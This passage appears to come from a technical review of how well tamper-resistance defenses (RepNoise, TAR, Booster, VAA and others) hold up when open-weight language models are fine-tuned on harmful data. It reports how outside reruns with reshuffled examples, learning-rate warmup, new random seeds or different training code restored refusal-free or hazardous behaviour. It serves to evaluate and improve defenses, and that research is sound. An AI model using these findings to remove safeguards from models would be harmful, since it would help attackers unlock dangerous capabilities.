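VAA on Zephyr is the only case in which harmfulness stayed low at every learning rate, but VAA had already lowered the model's capability before the attack began (0.425 against 0.664). If guessing earns about 0.25, VAA had removed more than half of the ability that these questions measure. Harmfulness may therefore have stayed low partly because the model had become worse at giving useful answers of any kind. Zloczower and colleagues don't separate refusals from incompetent answers, so we can't tell how much this contributed.

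### Why a rise in every run doesn't mean every defense failed

Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, but this count treats any increase as a failure, whether it is 0.022 or 0.520. The count also includes VAA's three runs on Zephyr. Most of the defended models scored close to zero before thousands of steps of purely harmful training, so their scores had little room to fall.

The size of the rise can also mislead, because a defense that lowers the starting score leaves more room for a later rise. If one model's score goes from 0.01 to 0.4 and another's goes from 0.2 to 0.4, the first shows a larger rise, but its defense has done no worse. Undefended Zephyr was already more harmful at release than five of its six defended versions, so most of the defenses had made the model safer before fine-tuning, which is normally the job of the original developer's safety training.

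A better test compares each defended model with its undefended original at the same step. On Llama-3.1, that comparison fully supports the pessimistic reading. The average rise of 0.372 can't be used this way because it comes without a matching figure for the undefended models. It also averages over three learning rates, the lowest of which was a milder attack.

The final score doesn't measure delay either. A defense that forced an attacker to train ten times as long would look ineffective at step 3,375 if the models with and without it had both leveled off by then. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defenses mostly delay malicious fine-tuning and don't prevent it. But harmfulness usually rose over the same stretch of training with and without a defense, which suggests the delays were often short. The first epoch lasts 1,125 steps, so a defense could still have delayed the rise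 in harmfulness by a few hundred steps within it.

The 72 runs are also not fully independent, because they come from 24 defended models, each attacked at three learning rates with the same examples in the same order.

The attackers used a single recipe and did not tailor it to each defense, which made the test easier to pass. This hardly matters where harmfulness rose to the undefended level, but where it stayed low, a different recipe might have succeeded. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether VAA on Zephyr would hold in a longer run.

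### What the design leaves open

Every run used the same random seed, dataset and training objective. Changing the seed had altered the outcome for RepNoise near the edge of its range, so the closer results here could well change in a rerun.

The experiment did not include RepNoise or the other defenses that remove harmful information, so it provides no evidence for or against them. RepNoise did well enough in its own tests to be an interesting candidate.

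The six defenses also may not fully represent the published methods. SAM-unlearning was originally designed to make a model forget hazardous biology. Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to harmful requests in general, and a failure of their adaptation needn't count against the original. For Booster and CTRAP, they used the last weights saved before training stopped. For the other four defenses, they chose among configurations using a score that combined harmfulness and capability. They used the same capability questions to report results, so those four defenses' capability scores may be slightly too high.

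The number of training steps and the number of different harmful examples also grow together during the first epoch. Each step adds eight new examples, and they start repeating only after step 1,125. Since most of the rise in harmfulness happened in the first epoch, the experiment can't separate the effect of extra steps from the effect of extra examples. Someone with only 100 harmful examples would have to repeat them many times, and the curve might look different.

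The learning-rate schedule covered all 3,375 steps, and the rate rose from zero over the first 337, so the score at step 104 is not equivalent to the result of a 104-step attack. Fifteen of the 21 checkpoints fall within that warmup. The first is identical to the released model because its only step had a learning rate of zero. The table compares the summed learning rate at several checkpoints with the sum for a run planned to end at the same step, with a proportionally shorter warmup. Both sums are in multiples of the peak rate.

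| Step | Harmful examples seen | Sum in the long run | Sum in a run planned to end there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.13 | 5 |
| 33 | 264 | 1.6 | 17 |
| 104 | 832 | 16 | 52 |
| 331 | 2,648 | 162 | 166 |
| 1,057 | 8,456 | 856 | 529 |

By this measure, a planned 33-step attack could move the weights about ten times as far as the first 33 steps of the long run. If a defense seems to hold for 100 steps, the warmup might be much of the reason. Zloczower and colleagues also warn that the early checkpoints don't show the least training an attacker would need. The difference disappears by step 331, and after that the long run is the stronger attack. This doesn't affect comparisons between a defended and an undefended model at the same step, since both followed the same schedule.

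### How long other studies trained

An attack of 3,375 steps has more steps than any run in the ten earlier studies surveyed by *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Those studies fine-tuned language models to recover hazardous biology knowledge, and the longest run in each study lasted between 8 and 3,000 steps. The table lists six of the studies, by the groups of Che; Muhamed; Tamirisa; Qi and Wei; Deeb and Roger; and Łucki, along with two later experiments. The last column multiplies steps by batch size to give the number of examples processed, counting repeats.

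| Study | Most steps | Largest batch | Most distinct examples | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 398 | 32 | 1,273 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 54,258 | 64,000 |
| Qi, Wei and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 50,000 | 64,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 628 | 6,280 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
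| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 80,000 | 160,000 |

The order of the rows changes completely depending on which column they are sorted by. Łucki and colleagues trained for six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues, but on one example at a time, so their model processed less than a twentieth as many examples. For the six surveyed studies, the last column is an upper limit, because O'Brien and colleagues recorded each maximum separately and the longest run may not have used the largest batch.

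These figures are the lengths of whole runs, so they don't show how long any defense held. Some attacks succeeded well before the run ended. The survey also leaves out attacks on refusals, and those attacks can run longer, as in the 100-epoch tests of Antibody.

### A model that never learned the material

The 10,000-step run in the last row tested a different kind of protection. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents about dual-use biology from the training data. They used a list of key terms to flag documents. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents during the last stage of training.

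They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. All four runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two used LoRA and two trained all the weights. The filtered models resisted throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues reported that they were more than ten times as resistant as the best defenses applied after pretraining. One of those defenses, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

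This is a strong result for one type of harm, but there are reasons not to treat 10,000 steps as the standard for other defenses. The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models was narrow. On a multiple-choice test with the easily guessed questions removed, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones about 34%, while guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues also give only one learning rate for the attack. If they used it for the two LoRA runs too, those attacks were probably weak, since LoRA usually needs a higher rate. Their graphs average all four runs, so two weak attacks would make the filtered models look more resistant.

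Filtering training data seems to do little to preserve refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text from the training data of one of them. After 1,218 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. It was also easier to manipulate with a few examples of harmful answers in the prompt. The researchers suggest that filtering can keep out precise knowledge, which a model has to learn from particular documents, but not a general willingness to comply. This would fit the success of the ten-example attack in 2023, since ten examples can teach a model to stop refusing but are too few to teach it virology.

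The two problems also differ in what the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, and note that the biology datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Someone who wants to remove refusals doesn't face that obstacle, since the 9,000 examples Zloczower and colleagues used in their experiment came from a free public collection.

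The protection is incomplete even for knowledge. No model, with or without circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that included a passage containing the answer.

### From thousands of examples to hundreds of steps

Defenses tend to look much stronger in the papers that introduce them than in later tests by other people. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defenses have lasted only several hundred steps in tests by outsiders.

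One side of that comparison is measured in examples and the other in steps. Ten thousand examples take 2,500 steps at a batch size of 4, but only 156 at a batch size of 64 and 78 at a batch size of 128. The 54,258 examples that Tamirisa and colleagues used would take about 424 steps at their largest batch size. "Tens of thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" could therefore describe the same amount of training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 preprint of the same work and gives both sides in steps, which makes the gap look at least tenfold, though some of that may be due to batch size.

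Defenses that do well in a mild test have repeatedly failed in a harsher one run by the same researchers. Hossain and colleagues, for example, tuned the settings of two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, against a deliberately weak LoRA attack that ran for at most 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. Tuning lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But when they ran their full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defenses, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82.

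A paper that reported only the weak attack would have shown an impressive result for Booster, and an outside tester who used the strong attack would have contradicted it, even though both measurements were correct. The two attacks differ in the share of harmful data as well as in length, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the extra steps.

Casper and colleagues also question whether needing a few thousand steps would deter anyone, since such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks take more time, with runs by O'Brien and colleagues lasting about 17 hours on two high-end processors, but that is still within reach of a determined individual.

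### What a step count leaves out

Multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives the number of examples processed, but examples also vary in length. In the attack by Zloczower and colleagues, each example contained at most 512 tokens, so the run processed less than 14 million tokens. The run by O'Brien and colleagues had only three times as many steps but processed more than 20 times as many tokens.

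Batch size also changes the effect of each step. Averaging the gradient over 128 examples removes much of the noise in a single-example gradient, so successive steps cancel each other less. With Adam, the largest possible step is about the same at either batch size, but 500 steps with the large batch will usually move the model farther in a consistent direction than 500 steps with one example each.

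A higher learning rate can make up for a shorter run. Both studies include LoRA runs. At the highest rate used by Zloczower and colleagues, the learning rate summed over all steps is about 0.17. Over the 10,000 steps used by O'Brien and colleagues, the sum is 0.2 if the rate stayed constant and about 0.1 if it decayed to zero. The attack by Zloczower and colleagues could therefore change LoRA's small trained matrices about as much as the other attack, which lasted three times as long.

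## Schedules, warmup and training code at the same nominal learning rate

Two fine-tuning runs with the same learning rate, data and number of steps can still produce very different models, because the schedule, the optimizer, the order of the examples and small details of the training code also affect the result. The best evidence comes from *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which reran the published tests of RepNoise and TAR at the original learning rates and found that both defenses often failed.

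### What a stated learning rate leaves open

The learning rate at a given step depends on the planned length of the run, as well as on the peak rate and the shape of the schedule. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of how some defensive training methods work, one-epoch and three-epoch runs both peak at 10⁻⁵, but at the end of the first epoch the rate is zero in the shorter run and 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ in the longer one.

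The same learning rate also produces steps of different sizes with different optimizers. In testing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues used rates between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for both Adam and gradient descent with momentum. A typical Adam step changes each weight by about 0.2 times the learning rate, so across 8 billion weights the step's length is about 18,000 times the learning rate. The length of a gradient descent step is the learning rate times the length of the gradient. If the gradient has length 1 and momentum multiplies the step by ten, the step is about 1,800 times shorter than Adam's. An attack with steps that short would hardly change a model, whether or not it had a defense.

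*DETER* (2026), which tries to build tamper resistance into a model during pretraining, reports that fine-tuning is weaker when its optimizer differs from the one used in pretraining. The best warmup also depended on the optimizer. A tester who copies a schedule from another paper may therefore unknowingly run a weak attack.

### RepNoise with the examples in a different order

Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR because both papers state clearly which attacks the defense should resist. They downloaded the protected models the developers had released and mostly used attacks the developers had already tried. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, first with the original code and then with their own, which uses a popular Hugging Face fine-tuning program.

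RepNoise had passed all six of its developers' main tests. Their code always presented the training examples in the same order and always chose the model's most likely next word, so repeating a test gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and changed nothing else. At learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as the undefended model. The published scores were within the range of the reruns. Qi and colleagues reproduced those scores exactly when they turned shuffling off, so the original measurements were correct, but each covered only one order of the examples.

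An attacker can try again with another order. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. A tester who runs the attack only once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail.

With their own training code, Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise more consistently, and the protected model became as harmful as the undefended one. One difference was that the original code trained the model to predict the question, the answer and the padding, which is filler that makes all the examples in a batch the same length, while the new code trained it only on the answer. If an example has 100 tokens and the longest in its batch has 400, three-quarters of its positions are padding. Training on padding may have weakened the original attack.

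The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, however. Qi and colleagues write in the main text that the two tests differed only in the training program, but an appendix says the original code picked the most likely words when generating answers, while the new code sampled them at random. This difference doesn't invalidate the evidence against RepNoise, because they put the undefended model through the same procedure.

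They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack the defense. When they repeated the test with separate sets of 699 test questions and up to 4,986 attack examples, they again found no significant difference between the protected and undefended models.

Changes in code can also make a defense look better. When Hossain and colleagues reimplemented T-Vaccine, they measured a harmfulness rate of 7%, compared with 14.97% in the original paper, at similar task accuracy. Another defense had little effect at its published learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so they raised the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The developer uses this rate when applying the defense, so a tester who copies the published value could end up attacking a model that was never properly protected.

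### TAR's claims and corrections

The main version of TAR is meant to prevent a model from regaining hazardous knowledge. It first pushes the activations that hazardous text produces toward random vectors, then trains the model against simulated 64-step attacks. The usual measure is accuracy on the biosecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25%.

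According to Qi and colleagues, the first version of the TAR paper, from August 2024, claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and tested 28 attacks. The revised version, published at ICLR 2025, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and tests up to 26 attacks, which last 500 steps by default.

Tamirisa and colleagues explain two problems they found between releasing their first model and releasing a retrained one in October 2024. Some hazardous material had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Qi and colleagues found that the first model, without any fine-tuning, scored above 45% on the biosecurity test when they put the questions in the usual chat format and extracted the answers from its full replies. The retrained model no longer had this weakness.

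The other problem was that a software library had replaced the random seeds Tamirisa and colleagues chose with its own default, so the test attacks presented their data only in orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing this, they found that results varied widely at 1,000 steps but were fairly consistent up to 500.

In the revised paper, the model protected by TAR averages 35.2% on the biosecurity test after attack, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 61.3% for the best competing method. Withstanding 500 attack steps after training against only 64 would be impressive. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 points on average, a drawback that Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge.

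The average obscures some of TAR's failures. Both groups found that LoRA could defeat TAR, but only two of the 26 biosecurity attacks use LoRA, so even if those two had restored all the lost knowledge, the average would have risen by only about three points. Qi and colleagues argue that a security test should emphasize the worst case, since an attacker will choose the method that works.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five attacks on the version designed for this and found an average success rate of 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* later varied the training settings and reported average success rates between 83% and 89% against TAR.

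### The TAR reruns

Qi and colleagues tested the corrected biosecurity model. The table shows three of the original attacks, all of which used full fine-tuning for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

| Batch size | Warmup | Originally reported accuracy | Best of five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | None | About chance | Above 60% |
| 64 | None | About 45% | Above 60% |
| 64 | 30 steps | About chance | Above 60% |

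The undefended model scores about 71%, so every attack came close to full recovery at least once. The original results were within the range of the reruns, as with RepNoise. The attacks succeeded more consistently with the Hugging Face program.

In an MIT graduate thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) tested TAR against full fine-tuning and methods that train fewer weights. TAR made models harder to tamper with than models without a safeguard, but the same attack succeeded from some initializations and failed from others.

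These reruns refute the claim of resistance to thousands of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues now report consistent results over 500 steps. The reruns lasted twice as long, so they are weaker evidence against this revised claim.

### Why some attacks on TAR failed

To find out why TAR sometimes held, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and gradient size during two of the attacks that had originally failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that such large updates broke the model before it could relearn anything.

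They checked this by raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training and letting it decline afterwards. The data, peak learning rate, batch size, number of steps and amount of compute stayed the same. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and the model recovered most of its accuracy in every run. Summed over all steps, the learning rates in the new schedule come to only about half the total of the old one. A larger sum therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack if the training is unstable.

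These attacks used AdamW, which doesn't directly turn a large gradient into a large step. A large gradient may instead mean that the loss surface is sharply curved, so even a step of normal size overshoots. AdamW's running average of squared gradients could then prolong the damage. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1,000 at the first step and 1 at every later step. With the default constants, the weight moves by only about 1% of the learning rate at step 100 and 4% at step 1,000, because the average still includes the first value. A brief spike could therefore stall an attack for most of its length, though neither group tested this.

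Tamirisa and colleagues interpret the failed attacks differently, as TAR working as intended. They wanted the attacker's loss to stay high throughout fine-tuning, and rejected an earlier objective because it raised the loss only in the first few steps. In one of their plots, the loss stays above 7 for all 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly one in 1,100, so it is nearly useless at predicting that text. They add that simulating longer attacks during TAR's training kept the loss high for longer.

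Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledge that when hazardous knowledge stays low after an attack, the model's other abilities are low too, and they argue that this is the attacker's problem. That is reasonable if attackers can't avoid the loss of abilities, but Qi and colleagues avoided it with an ordinary change to the learning-rate schedule. None of the simulated attacks in TAR's training used warmup, which may be why a gradual start worked so well. Tamirisa and colleagues had already fixed one weakness by adding a new kind of simulated attack to the training, which cut accuracy after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. Training against gradual starts might help in the same way, but they don't report trying it.

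The knowledge also seems to have remained in the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it only on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, and its biosecurity score largely recovered. That text had been filtered for relevance to biology, so the model might have relearned some answers from it. But in some runs its scores on chemical and cybersecurity questions recovered too, which is hard to explain by learning from biology text. RepNoise had a similar weakness. Training on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. By contrast, Tamirisa and colleagues found little recovery after training on economics text at a tenth of the learning rate.

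### When a failed attack is evidence for a defense

An attack can fail because the defense worked or because the model didn't train properly. If the defended model's loss on harmful answers falls about as far as an undefended model's, and the defended model still refuses new harmful requests, that is good evidence for the defense. If the loss spikes or never falls, the tester has learned only that these settings failed to train this model.

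Defenses such as TAR and SpecDef are harder to judge because they are designed to make training fail. A high loss can mean that the defense worked, but only if the loss stays high when the tester seriously tries to stabilize training, which requires testing more than one schedule.

The size of the gradient is another warning sign. In *The Warmup Dilemma* (2025), a study of speech recognition and translation models, gradient size stayed below 25 after the first steps of successful runs, while an unsuccessful run had spikes above 100 and even 200. Those thresholds won't carry over to every language model, but a tester can compare the defended model's gradient curve with that of an undefended model trained the same way.

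The whole curve matters here, as it does with VAA on Qwen3, because an attacker can stop training early. In one run in *Shifting the Gradient*, the researchers deliberately altered the gradients, and the loss fell to 2.03 before rising to 7.61 by the end.

A falling loss can also mislead if the code includes padding in the average, as RepNoise's does. The loss can then fall because the model has learned to predict padding, even if it has learned little about answering harmful requests. Testers therefore need to plot the loss on the answers alone.

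## Harmless training data, tuned baselines and equal task accuracy

Poor settings can also flatter a defense by making the undefended model look worse than it needs to. Testers usually measure a defense's benefit as

benefit = harmfulness without the defense − harmfulness with it

Mild training can keep the harmfulness measured with a defense low whether or not the defense works. Careless settings can raise the harmfulness measured after ordinary fine-tuning, which matters most when the training data is harmless. A tester playing the attacker should look for the settings that do the most damage. But honest users tune for task accuracy, so a defense helps them only if it beats ordinary fine-tuning with sensible settings.

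Even when baselines aren't tuned, a defense's measured benefit can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which a small Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on harmless data, 95% after fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA, and 99% after fine-tuning with SaLoRA. SaLoRA's gain was therefore 17 points over the original model but only four over ordinary LoRA.

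### A warning from research on LoRA

Untuned baselines are already a known problem in research on task accuracy. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, surveyed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 gave results at a single learning rate. They then compared nine of these versions with ordinary LoRA, tuning the learning rate for each. The best rates differed, in one case by a factor of ten, but the best scores were all within 1–2% of each other.

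*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how comparing methods at one fixed learning rate can mislead. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, a variant called LoRA-GA solved 64.1% of GSM8K math problems and ordinary LoRA solved 52.8%. But across rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, ordinary LoRA's best result was higher than those of most variants. Anyone who tested only the lowest rate would have credited LoRA-GA with an 11-point gain that a better learning rate could also have produced in ordinary LoRA.

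### Tuning ordinary fine-tuning for safety

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of the reported damage from harmless data has a similar cause. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 14,400 Dolly examples, starting from the settings that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used in 2023: a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 8 on each of two processors. They then varied four settings:

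- the learning rate, from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵
- the batch size, from 16 to 256
- gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, from 1 batch to 20
- the number of epochs, from 1 to 10

Their main measure of harm, the attack success rate, is the share of 520 harmful requests that the model answered without any phrase from a list of typical refusals. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 1 (safe) to 5. They measured utility with MT-Bench, a set of general conversation questions scored out of 10.

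| Training data | Method | Utility | Attack success | GPT-4o harm grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default settings | 4.46 | 15.96% | 1.59 |
| Dolly | Tuned settings | 4.89 | 4.62% | 1.34 |
| Dolly | Added safety examples | 4.30 | 4.81% | 1.42 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.70% | 1.02 |
| Alpaca | Default settings | 4.98 | 18.46% | 1.63 |
| Alpaca | Tuned settings | 4.67 | 8.08% | 1.34 |
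| Alpaca | Added safety examples | 4.97 | 9.81% | 1.55 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 5.38 | 3.08% | 1.05 |

On Dolly, tuning cut the number of successful requests from 83 to 24. Adding safety examples to the training data lowered attack success by 11 points compared with the default run, but it had no safety advantage over the tuned run, and its utility was lower. Some defenses still beat the tuned run on safety. A-GEM, which blocks updates that would raise the loss on stored safety examples, reduced attack success to 0.58%, though utility fell to 3.81.

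Kim and colleagues also tuned the training settings for the ten "obedient agent" examples from 2023, and the attack success rate fell from 45.77% to zero. But an attacker who has the model's weights would go back to the settings that made the attack succeed.

The refusal list is crude because it includes "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!". An answer that explained how to commit a crime and mentioned that it was illegal would count as safe. When GPT-4o grades the answers, the change is in the same direction but looks smaller. On Dolly the average grade fell only from 1.59 to 1.34, and both averages are close to the safe end of the scale.

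Tuning also helped other models, but more attacks still succeeded against them. With Dolly as the training data, tuning cut attack success from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. When the researchers disguised the harmful requests, the tuned Qwen model still complied with 66.7% of them, compared with 83.1% at the default settings. All three tuned models also scored five to nine points lower on harmless requests written in the same elaborate style, so some of the added safety may have come from making the models less helpful.

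### Did the tuned model learn as much?

Most of the changes that Kim and colleagues recommend reduce how far the weights move. For example, raising the batch size from 16 to 256 cuts one epoch of their Dolly data from 900 steps to 56, so if the learning rate stays the same, the learning rate summed over all steps falls by a factor of 16. Gradient accumulation has the same effect. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved farther tended to be more harmful.

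Because a small learning rate might simply mean less learning, they trained the slower runs for more epochs and checked utility with MT-Bench, which doesn't test whether a model has learned what is in Dolly. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports MT-Bench scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat of 5.40 before fine-tuning, 3.92 after training on all of Alpaca and 3.36 after training on all of Dolly. The two groups may have graded differently, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, if fine-tuning on these datasets lowers MT-Bench scores, a run that barely changed the model would look good on both safety and utility.

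This weakens the claim that tuning preserves safety without hurting task performance. A stronger test would use a task that has right and wrong answers and that the original model does badly on. Kim and colleagues also don't list the combination of settings used for the tuned model or describe a separate set of harmful requests for choosing it. If they used the same 520 requests to pick the safest of many runs, some of the improvement could be luck.

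Their result shows that the default settings were a poor baseline for judging defenses on Dolly. A paper that tested a defense with those settings could report a gain of more than ten points, even though changing only the batch size or learning rate could have produced the same gain.

### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues found tuning expensive and proposed a cheaper alternative, an exponential moving average of the weights. After each step, the software updates a second copy of the model:

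aₜ = μaₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)wₜ

Here wₜ stands for the weights after step t, aₜ for the running average and μ for the share of the old average that carries over. The average is meant to change more smoothly than the weights and keep some of the original model's safety training.

| μ | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 4.46 | 15.96% |
| 0.01 | 4.00 | 10.19% |
| 0.25 | 4.33 | 2.70% |
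| 0.4 | 3.29 | 0.0% |

The method also reduced attack success on the other two models, to 3.1% for Qwen and 1.5% for Phi, and it degraded their answers to harmless requests less than tuning did.

It is hard to see how the published formula could produce these results. If μ is 0.25, the original weights' direct share of the average shrinks by a factor of four at every step. After ten steps it is about one in a million, so the average is almost identical to the latest weights. Perhaps the average replaces the weights after each step, and training continues from there. The formula would then shorten every step by a quarter, which is the same as lowering the learning rate by a quarter. Neither version seems enough to cut attack success from 16% to 2.7%. The result for μ = 0.01 is even harder to explain, since averaging that weak should do almost nothing.

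The experiments may have used a different rule from the one in the paper, which also gives two values for μ (0.1 in the text and 0.25 in the table of results). The software may have kept pulling the model back toward its original weights. That would fit the MT-Bench score of 5.38 after training on Alpaca, which is close to the 5.40 that Guan and colleagues measured for the model before fine-tuning. If so, the method is another way to limit how far the weights move, and it needs to be compared with an undefended run whose weights moved equally little.

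### Which harmless data, and at what learning rate

Guan and colleagues also measured how the learning rate affects the harm caused by training on harmless data, but they selected the examples to be as damaging as possible. They scored each Dolly example by the squared length of its gradient, adjusted the score to favor longer answers, and kept the top 100. After training on these, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness was 3.71 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.21 after training on 100 random examples and 1.18 before fine-tuning. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and leveled off at rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

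They suggest a lower learning rate as a simple way to reduce the damage. At learning rates on the plateau, an undefended model is about as harmful as this data can make it, so a defense has the most room to show a benefit. A lower rate that still teaches the task might do little damage for a defense to prevent. The plateau won't fall at the same learning rates on ordinary datasets, though, because training runs differ so much in length. With 100 examples, a batch size of 20 and five epochs, a run takes 25 steps, while a full epoch of Dolly at the same batch size takes more than 700.

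A higher learning rate doesn't always make a model less safe. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues trained the model on the 100 damaging examples and then on 2,000 clinical questions. Harmfulness after the second stage was 3.39 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 3.20 at 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.78 at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The clinical training seems to have overwritten part of the earlier damage, with higher learning rates overwriting more of it.

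The type of data can matter as much as the learning rate. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on five harmless datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. Every run used the same LoRA settings, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a batch size of 8 and 200 steps. The table shows how many of the 21 runs on each instruction dataset raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points.

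| Training data | Runs with a rise of 10 points or more | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

The other two datasets, GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions, hardly affected refusals, except that OLMo-2-13B's compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with between 0.3% and 1.4% after training on either of these two datasets. A defense tested on that model with GSM8K at those settings would have almost no safety loss to prevent. Yet *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defense, reports that ordinary LoRA on GSM8K caused substantial safety loss in the same model. The two studies may differ in grading or training length, and the contrast alone doesn't show that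 either is wrong. But when an undefended model is much less safe in a defense paper than in independent work, readers should check its training settings before crediting the defense.

Chance can also make an undefended model look unsafe. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, compliance rates differed by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26, between runs that differed only in the random seed. A defense that does nothing could therefore appear to help if it were compared with one unlucky run.

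### Longer training and recovery

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) propose choosing settings by how well the model learns its task. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets. Four have answers that software can check: GSM8K, ARC (school science questions), Science10k (harder science questions with written reasoning) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The fifth was Alpaca. For each model and dataset, they tried two LoRA ranks, applied LoRA either to all the main weight matrices in each layer or to only two kinds of them, and saved the model after each of five epochs. Llama Guard 3 then judged the saved models' answers to 1,840 harmful requests.

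Task accuracy generally rose throughout training, so a user would most likely choose the last checkpoint. Safety usually got worse in the first two epochs and then improved. By the end, both models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen-4B was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-1B, ended up more harmful on average. A tester who stopped after one or two epochs would therefore often have measured the undefended model when it was near its least safe and had not fully learned the task.

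More training therefore does not always mean more harm, but the reason for the recovery is unknown. In every run by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the learning rate rose to a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁴ during a short warmup and then declined steadily. The first two epochs account for about 62% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last epoch for only 4%. Safety got worse while the steps were large and recovered as they shrank, so the recovery could depend on the declining rate as much as on the extra training. Repeating the runs at a constant rate would help separate the two.

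An earlier study from the same institute found no recovery. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca for five epochs, with five random seeds. Harmfulness either kept rising or stayed at its raised level. At one checkpoint, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

The two studies may have covered different parts of the same curve. Fraser and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. Summed over every training step in all five epochs, their learning rates total at most 0.023, compared with about 0.13 for the first epoch on Alpaca alone in the later study. The earlier models may never have moved far enough to reach the stage at which safety recovers.

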